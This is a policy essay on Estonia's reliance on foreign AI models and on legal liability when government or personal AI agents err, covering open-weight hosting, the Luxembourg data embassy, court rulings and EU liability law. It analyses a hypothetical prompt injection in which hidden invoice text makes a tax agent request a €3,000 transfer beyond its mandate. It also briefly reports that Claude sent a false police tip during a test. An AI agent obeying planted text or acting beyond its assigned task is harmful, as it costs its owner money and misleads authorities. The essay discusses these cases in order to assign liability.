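The suppliers also need to be under different governments, because one order from Washington could stop two American companies from supplying their models, even if they compete on price. Alliances don't remove this risk. The June order applied to every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries. Estonia has joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI and its supply chains, as an observer, and the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs presents this as a way to reduce dependence on unreliable suppliers.

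### Open-weight models on state servers

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. When a developer publishes them, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. An Estonian office could keep such an open-weight model on state servers, where no supplier could raise its price, read its traffic or switch it off.

In late 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed ones. That gap matters for advanced research, but much less for explaining how to renew a driving licence. Estonian may be a bigger obstacle, since a model strong in English and Chinese can still make grammatical mistakes in Estonian.

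Running a Chinese model's published weights on an Estonian server doesn't send any text to China. But the model's developers chose its training material, and testing can't easily rule out slanted answers or hidden behaviour. The developers may also stop publishing new versions, and the state would then have to keep an ageing model or find another.

Hardware and staff make up most of the cost of hosting an open model. Suppose the state buys four servers for €400,000 each and uses them for four years, employs six engineers at €80,000 a year, and pays €50,000 a year for electricity. These invented figures add up to €930,000 a year, which is more than twice the cost of renting Fable 5.2 for the short questions but far less than the agent's bill. The comparison assumes that four servers could handle the busiest hour and that the open model could do the work. Offices could also rent an open model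 from a hosting company, probably for much less than Fable, and switch to another host if the price rose.

State servers would still contain foreign chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on chip exports that put much of eastern Europe, including Estonia, in a less favoured group than most of western Europe. In ERR News' *Computer scientists*, a computer scientist warned that the limits would slow business activity. President Trump later withdrew the rule. A similar rule could limit how many chips Estonia may buy, but the servers it already had would keep working, which is an advantage over a rented model.

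### European computing and Estonian-language models

Estonia can't pay for large data centres alone, so much of the European debate is about sharing them. Katkovska and Gūtmanis (2026) explain in *Jaunās digitālās drošības prioritātes Eiropā un Latvijā* that every member state will have to help finance and carry out a new EU programme to reduce dependence on American and Chinese technology companies. The EU also plans very large AI computing centres, called gigafactories.

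Building the gigafactories in Europe doesn't guarantee European control. Mehammer (2026) reports in *Europas KI-gigafabrikker kan bli avhengige av USA* that Ellen Strålberg of the Norwegian Board of Technology warns they could themselves become dependent on the United States. Chang (2026) describes a similar finding from Stanford University in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*. "Sovereign AI" products from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI give governments more say over where data are stored and whose law applies, but not over the underlying technology. These products may help with privacy, but wouldn't necessarily have kept working under the June order.

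Developers can adapt an open-weight model to Estonian by training it further on Estonian text, as researchers at the University of Tartu did in 2024 with Meta's Llama 2, so the state doesn't need to train a model from scratch for the language. This costs a small fraction of what the original model did, but someone has to repeat the work when a better base model appears, or the Estonian version will fall behind newer models in everything except Estonian. The state could also publish more official text and a good set of Estonian-language tests for AI models, which would help both local developers and foreign suppliers.

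Experts in Estonia disagree about how much of its own AI the country should build. The computer scientist Tanel Tammet wants Estonia to have its own computing power and develop its own models, because it would otherwise be very vulnerable in a crisis (AI Eesti's *Tanel Tammet*). At TalTech, Tauno Otto and Maksim Jenihhin favour tailored models built with EU resources and open technology, but Jenihhin warns in TalTech's *AI at the gates* (2025) that Estonia can't avoid depending on others for chips. Kull wants independence from foreign services only "where it matters". Companies also have an interest in the answer. In a paid article in Äripäev, *Eesti ehitas digiriigi. Aga kes kontrollib selle tehisaru?* (2026), the language-technology company Tilde asks whether Estonia is building on technology it doesn't control.

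### The data embassy in Luxembourg

Estonia has already prepared for losing its own data centres by keeping copies of its most important registers in a Luxembourg government data centre, under an agreement signed in 2017. Luxembourg's authorities may not enter the Estonian part without permission, much as they may not enter an embassy. If an invasion or a cyberattack disabled the servers in Estonia, the state could restore its land and population registers from these copies.

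The data embassy works because Estonia owns the data and has the right to copy them. But Estonia has no copy of a rented model to store there. If Russia occupied Tallinn, officials abroad could still use the model, since it runs elsewhere. If the US government cut off access, though, the servers in Luxembourg would hold a complete set of registers but no model to run the agents that use them.

A supplier could place a copy of a closed model in the data embassy, but it would probably refuse, because the weights are its most valuable secret. Even if it agreed, the United States could find this arrangement easier to forbid than ordinary online access, because the weights are, according to Rozenshtein, the clearest fit for American export controls.

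An open-weight model fits the precedent much better. Estonia could store the weights in Luxembourg beside the registers, but it would also need AI servers there, which cost far more than storage. It would also have to test that the agents worked with the restored registers, since an untested backup may fail when needed.

### The case for renting the best model

There is a good argument that a small state should worry less about ownership and use the best model it can get. Citizens want correct answers, and most don't mind where the model runs. Choosing a weaker model for its independence would mean more mistakes every day in exchange for protection against a shutdown that has so far lasted 19 days and affected two models. Newer closed models are also better at resisting planted instructions, so an older open model might be less safe as well as less capable.

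Estonia's trouble paying to maintain its AI projects strengthens this argument, because a national model would need far more maintenance than a chatbot. When a country rents a model, the provider maintains it and spreads the cost over millions of customers. Estonia has taken this approach in education, where its AI Leap programme brings tools from leading global AI companies into classrooms, according to the Tallinn Digital Summit.

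The argument is convincing as long as officials can still do the work themselves. In 2026 a three-week interruption would be an inconvenience for most Estonian offices. If agents handled most applications for ten years and the offices cut staff accordingly, the same interruption could leave thousands of people without benefits. The risk therefore grows as successful agents replace staff, and a state is most likely to ignore it while the service is working well.

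A reasonable compromise is to rent the best model for work that can wait and keep a tested open-weight model for urgent work. A building permit can usually be delayed by 19 days, but rent support due on Friday has to be paid on time. The reserve model could be slower and less fluent, as long as it can read an application and pass the facts to an official. RIA could test this by switching off the rented model for one day a year, with notice, and counting the cases left unfinished that evening.

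## Who is liable when an agent makes a mistake

An agent's mistake can cost someone a rent payment or a tax refund. In June the Estonian government promised clarity about "who is ultimately responsible" for agents, but ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia aims to be first to give AI agents official digital IDs* points out that the announcement did not explain how responsibility would be assigned. For now, Estonians have to rely on older laws written for people and ordinary products.

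The table applies those laws to three invented cases. The last column is the least certain, because it depends on how courts would treat a mandate for software.

| | A municipality's agent gives wrong advice | A personal agent files a false tax return within its mandate | Planted text makes a personal agent exceed its mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the act binds | Nobody, since advice is not a decision | The owner | Probably nobody, if the office could see the mandate |
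| Who can undo it | The municipality or a court | The owner or the tax authority | The office that accepted the request, or a court |
| Who compensates | The municipality | The supplier in theory, but usually nobody | The office, which can pursue the attacker |
| What the claimant must prove | The wrong answer, and that it caused the loss | A breach of the supplier's contract | The limits of the mandate, and that the agent exceeded them |

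### A missed benefit

Suppose a widow asks her municipality's AI assistant for the deadline to apply for help with her heating bill. It tells her 31 March, but the correct date is 28 February, and she misses out on €600.

If an agent gives a person the wrong date for a benefit, the mistake doesn't entitle her to the benefit. But Estonian authorities have a legal duty to explain people's rights and the steps they need to take, and giving a wrong date breaches that duty. Under the Riigikogu's *State Liability Act* (2001), as in force until the end of 2024, the authority whose unlawful activity caused the damage has to pay for it. An official who gave the same wrong answer would not owe her anything personally.

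However, she can't start by asking for compensation, because the Act allows it only for damage she could not have prevented or repaired by challenging what the authority did. She should therefore apply late, attach a copy of the chat and ask the municipality to excuse the delay. If it refuses, she can file a challenge or go to an administrative court. According to ACA-Europe, an association of supreme administrative courts, the court can annul a decision, order a new one or award compensation. If she lets the refusal stand and sues for the €600 a year later, she will probably lose.

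If she can no longer get the benefit, she can claim her loss from the municipality, which has two months to reply. If it refuses, she has 30 days to go to court. She has to show that the assistant gave her the wrong date, that she would otherwise have applied in time, and that she would have qualified. Without a copy of the chat, she depends on the municipality having kept one.

The municipality may have a defence, because an authority doesn't have to pay if it could not have prevented the damage even with all the care its task required. It might argue that every language model occasionally makes mistakes. That argument seems weak when the mistake is a wrong deadline, because the office could have had an ordinary program supply the date. The argument would be stronger if the widow had described unusual circumstances that no tester could have foreseen. A court can also reduce the compensation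 if she contributed to the loss, for example by ignoring a letter with the correct date.

The municipality may then want to recover the compensation it paid from the software supplier. The Act lets an authority reclaim compensation from people and companies that performed its public duties, but a company that only sold it a licence may not qualify. The municipality's claim would then depend on its contract with the supplier.

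### Court rulings on chatbots

The best-known ruling on wrong chatbot advice is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from February 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot said customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but another page on the same website ruled out claims after the journey. A tribunal in British Columbia awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. It saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't. It also rejected what it understood to be the airline's argument, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

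German courts have taken a similar view of false statements about third parties. In 2024 a court in Kiel held the operator of a business information site responsible for an automated entry that wrongly listed a company as about to be deleted for lack of assets. ComplexDiscovery reports that in May 2026 a Munich court issued a preliminary injunction holding Google responsible for inaccurate content in its AI Overviews. Google said it would appeal.

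In 2025 a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT had invented an embezzlement accusation against Mark Walters, a radio host. OpenAI had warned users about errors, and the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. A warning on its chat page might therefore help the municipality a little. But an office that has a duty to explain deadlines and offers a chatbot for that purpose can hardly expect people to disregard the answers.

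Air Canada was free to give Moffatt a discount, but a public agency may lack the legal authority to pay someone its agent misinformed. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired welder had lost six months of disability payments because he followed outdated advice from a US Navy employee. The Supreme Court refused to order the payments because Congress had not authorised them for someone with his earnings. Estonia's Act offers a way around this by letting the widow claim compensation for unlawful conduct even if she can no longer claim the benefit.

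### A false tax return

Suppose Mari Tamm, the imaginary carpenter, now lets her bookkeeping agent file her VAT returns as well as prepare them. The agent misses an invoice, and the return understates her tax by €2,400.

Tamm is responsible for the return. In civil law, a representative's act binds the person they represent if it falls within the authority that person gave them. Strictly, software can't be a representative, because a representative has to be a person. European courts usually reach the same result by treating a computer's declaration as its user's own. Germany's Federal Court of Justice did so in 2012, in a case where a customer had typed "still unknown" as a second passenger's name and an airline's booking system had accepted it. The court asked how a human reader would have understood the entry, and found that the customer had no contract for the second seat. German law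 was a major model for Estonia's civil code.

Tamm can correct the return herself, or the tax authority can reassess it, normally within three years. She owes the €2,400 in any case, so her loss is the interest, which comes to about €526 after a year at Estonia's usual rate of 0.06% a day. The authority can collect the tax and interest without proving that she was careless, although a criminal conviction for tax fraud would require intent.

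To recover the €526 from the supplier, Tamm would have to prove that the agent didn't do what the contract promised. The supplier could reply that she had given the agent incomplete records. Software contracts also commonly cap the supplier's liability at the fees paid over a set period. If Tamm pays €20 a month and the cap is one year's fees, she can recover at most €240. Estonian law doesn't let a supplier exclude liability for a deliberate breach, and courts can strike out unfair standard terms. But Tamm bought the software for her business, so she has less protection than a consumer. Few people would go to court over such a sum, so owners will bear most such losses themselves.

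### A hijacked agent

Now suppose that hidden text in an invoice makes Tamm's agent ask the tax authority to transfer a €3,000 credit from her tax account to a stranger's bank account. Her mandate doesn't allow such requests. The authority's system should refuse, but it pays without checking her mandate.

The result depends on whether the law treats the agent as a representative or a tool. Under the rules for representatives, a request outside the mandate doesn't bind Tamm unless she approves it later or had knowingly let the agent appear to have that power. The authority would still owe her €3,000 and would have to recover the money from the stranger. If the agent is a tool, its request counts as Tamm's own statement, like a letter she posted by mistake, and she could bear the loss.

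The rule for representatives seems much better here. The authority could read the mandate and refuse the request, while Tamm couldn't see what her agent was doing. If she had to bear the loss, authorities would have little reason to check mandates. Parliament could settle this with one sentence saying that a request outside a registered mandate doesn't bind the agent's owner.

If the agent had used Tamm's own open session, she would have no mandate to cite and would have to prove that software made the request against her wishes.

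Contracts with private companies are harder to undo, because a shop may have no access to the mandate. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal held that a trading platform had no right to reverse cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software. That test works for a program that always follows its code, but an AI agent could act on a sentence hidden in a later invoice, which neither its developer nor its owner could have known about in advance.

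If the agent pays from a bank account, EU payment rules generally require the bank to refund an unauthorised payment, less up to €50, unless the customer was grossly negligent. It is unclear whether giving an agent access to the account counts as gross negligence. Some companies have set their own rules. According to ComplexDiscovery, the American retailer Target treats purchases by an authorised agent as the customer's own, while American Express has promised to protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error.

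### What the new product liability rules cover

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers AI and other software, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. The law firm Reed Smith notes that companies can't exclude this liability by contract. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The law firm Covington (2025) explains that a court may presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use. The court may also presume the defect or the link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what is to be presumed is likely.

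These are substantial improvements for people harmed by software, but they wouldn't help in any of the three cases. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, and excludes purely financial losses such as the widow's €600, Tamm's interest or her missing credit. If the hijacked agent had deleted Tamm's family photos, she might have a claim against its maker. The attacker's part in the damage would not reduce the maker's liability if a defect had also contributed.

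EU countries have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Estonia looked unlikely to meet this deadline. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), a June survey, placed it among the countries with no significant progress. Covington's survey, updated on 17 August, listed eight countries with published bills and three with adopted laws, and Estonia was in neither group. Albania, which is not yet an EU member, expects to change its civil code by the end of the year, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026).

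In a formal statement, *Eesti avaldus* (Council of the EU, 2024), Estonia supported the directive's aim but objected to its rules on evidence. It argued that claimants in product cases would find it harder to get a court's help in collecting evidence than claimants in other Estonian cases, which might raise constitutional problems. This objection is serious because access to evidence matters a great deal when the supplier holds all the records.

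If Estonia is late in writing the directive into national law, a person generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. Judges would have to interpret existing Estonian law in line with the directive as far as they could. That law already treats computer software as a product, so it is closer to the directive than the law in some other countries. Someone who loses money because of the delay might also have a claim against the Estonian state.

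The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December. The Council of the EU's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected this date by one day. Covington notes that manufacturers are also liable for defects that arise after the sale while they still control the product, for example because they failed to provide a security update. Suppliers of AI agents usually keep such control because they keep updating the software.

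### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the software's harmful output. It might have helped claimants recover financial losses that the product rules exclude, where national law allows such claims.

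In 2025 the Commission withdrew the proposal on AI liability as part of an effort to simplify EU law, and in October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to bring it back. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared faulty AI to an exploding phone charger, which nobody would call innovative. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

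The AI Act may prevent some harm, and it lets authorities fine companies, but fines don't compensate people who are harmed. Van Sparrentak wants a liability law to cover testing and development. Jahangir (2026) writes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with agents have brought responsibility before commercial release into the debate. For example, Claude sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during a test. Product liability is poorly suited to such cases because it starts when a company puts a product on the market or into service.

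### Estonia's kratt debate

Estonians have argued about the legal status of software since 2017, when the government began to discuss a "kratt law". In Estonian folklore, a kratt is a servant that its master builds from hay and old tools and must keep busy, or it turns on him. The debate grew out of work on self-driving cars, and officials considered giving software the status of a "robot-agent", a legal category between a person and property. Earlier that year, the European Parliament had suggested that the EU consider a status of "electronic person" for the most autonomous robots.

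The Estonian government set up an expert group in March 2018 and later commissioned a legal analysis from TalTech and a law firm. *Kuidas elada koos krattidega?* (Kerikmäe, Minn and Pärgmäe, 2019) summarises the conclusions. The group saw no need for a single kratt law or for changes to the foundations of the legal system. It regarded a kratt as a human tool that carries out a task set by a person and directly or indirectly expresses that person's will, even if it appears to have great freedom. People would therefore remain the subjects of the law. The group saw no need to regulate a "superkratt" with a will of its own because it thought one was impossible at the time and in the near future.

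The group did recommend smaller changes. One was to state explicitly that a kratt's actions count as those of the public body that uses it, so the body could not escape liability by blaming the developer. For private users, the group suggested considering a similar rule, along with voluntary or compulsory insurance for high-risk uses. It also wanted criminal law to cover people who commit crimes through software.

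Agents now fit the group's description of a tool less well. Claude sent its false tip while carrying out an assigned exercise, but nobody wanted it to send that message. The group's conclusion still stands, because people are already liable for things that don't express their will. A dog's owner, for example, pays for its bite even if he told it to sit. Estonia's 2026 plans keep the group's position, and the agent code bill would not make software a legal person.

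### Arguments over legal personhood

The main argument for legal personhood is that an agent can cause harm without anyone being clearly at fault. If the agent were a legal person with its own money, the victim could claim from it without establishing whether the owner or the developer had made the mistake. Companies are already legal persons without being human. Limited liability might also encourage a carpenter, for example, to use an agent, because she would not be risking her house. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed similar "non-human corporations", which would be operated by software and have limited liability.

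The weakness of this argument is that an agent has no money unless somebody provides it, and a victim who wins a claim against an unfunded agent gets nothing. If the law requires the owner to provide €50,000, compulsory insurance for the same sum would protect the victim equally well without making the software a legal person. Similarly, in ancient Rome a master could let a slave, who was not a legal person, trade with a separate fund, and creditors could often claim only up to the fund's value.

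Personhood could also shield developers, who would have less reason to fix an agent if they knew that a lawsuit could reach only the agent's account. Mark Riedl and Deven Desai, professors at the Georgia Institute of Technology, point out that human agents who act improperly can face lawsuits or prosecution, while software faces no equivalent risk. Unlike software, a company has directors whom a court can fine or disqualify.

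It would also be hard to define which software counts as the legal person. If Tamm's agent incurs a debt on Monday, the supplier updates it on Tuesday, and she runs three copies on Wednesday, a court would have to decide which version or copy owes the debt. The expert group suggests treating an agent's actions as its user's and considering insurance where the danger is high. These suggestions avoid the problem and seem clearly better for the agents that exist now.

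### What an agent code can prove

The agent code would close only part of the accountability gap that its supporters say it would close. In the hijacking case, the code and the mandate could show that the request was made under the code of Tamm's agent and exceeded her permission, which is most of what she needs to show against the tax authority. They would help less with the false return, because several different causes would leave the same official record.

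| What went wrong | Who was probably at fault | Evidence that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Tamm forgot to upload the invoice | The owner | The files she gave the agent |
| The agent misread a clear invoice | The developer or operator | The software version, its record of steps and a repeat test |
| The tax authority's instructions were wrong | The service | The instructions as published that day |
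| Hidden text changed a figure | The attacker, and perhaps the developer | The original invoice file |

In every row of the table, the tax authority's log would show the same agent code, a valid mandate and a return with the wrong total. The code shows whom the agent acted for, but most of the evidence about fault is on Tamm's computer or with a supplier that may be abroad and may delete its records after a month.

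A person can claim compensation from the state up to three years after learning of the damage, so the evidence has to last at least that long. Parliament could require operators that connect agents to public services to record each filed document, the software version and the material the agent read, and to give the owner a copy on request. To avoid creating another large store of private data, the law could instead let owners keep the full record while the operator stores only a digital fingerprint that shows whether the record has been changed.
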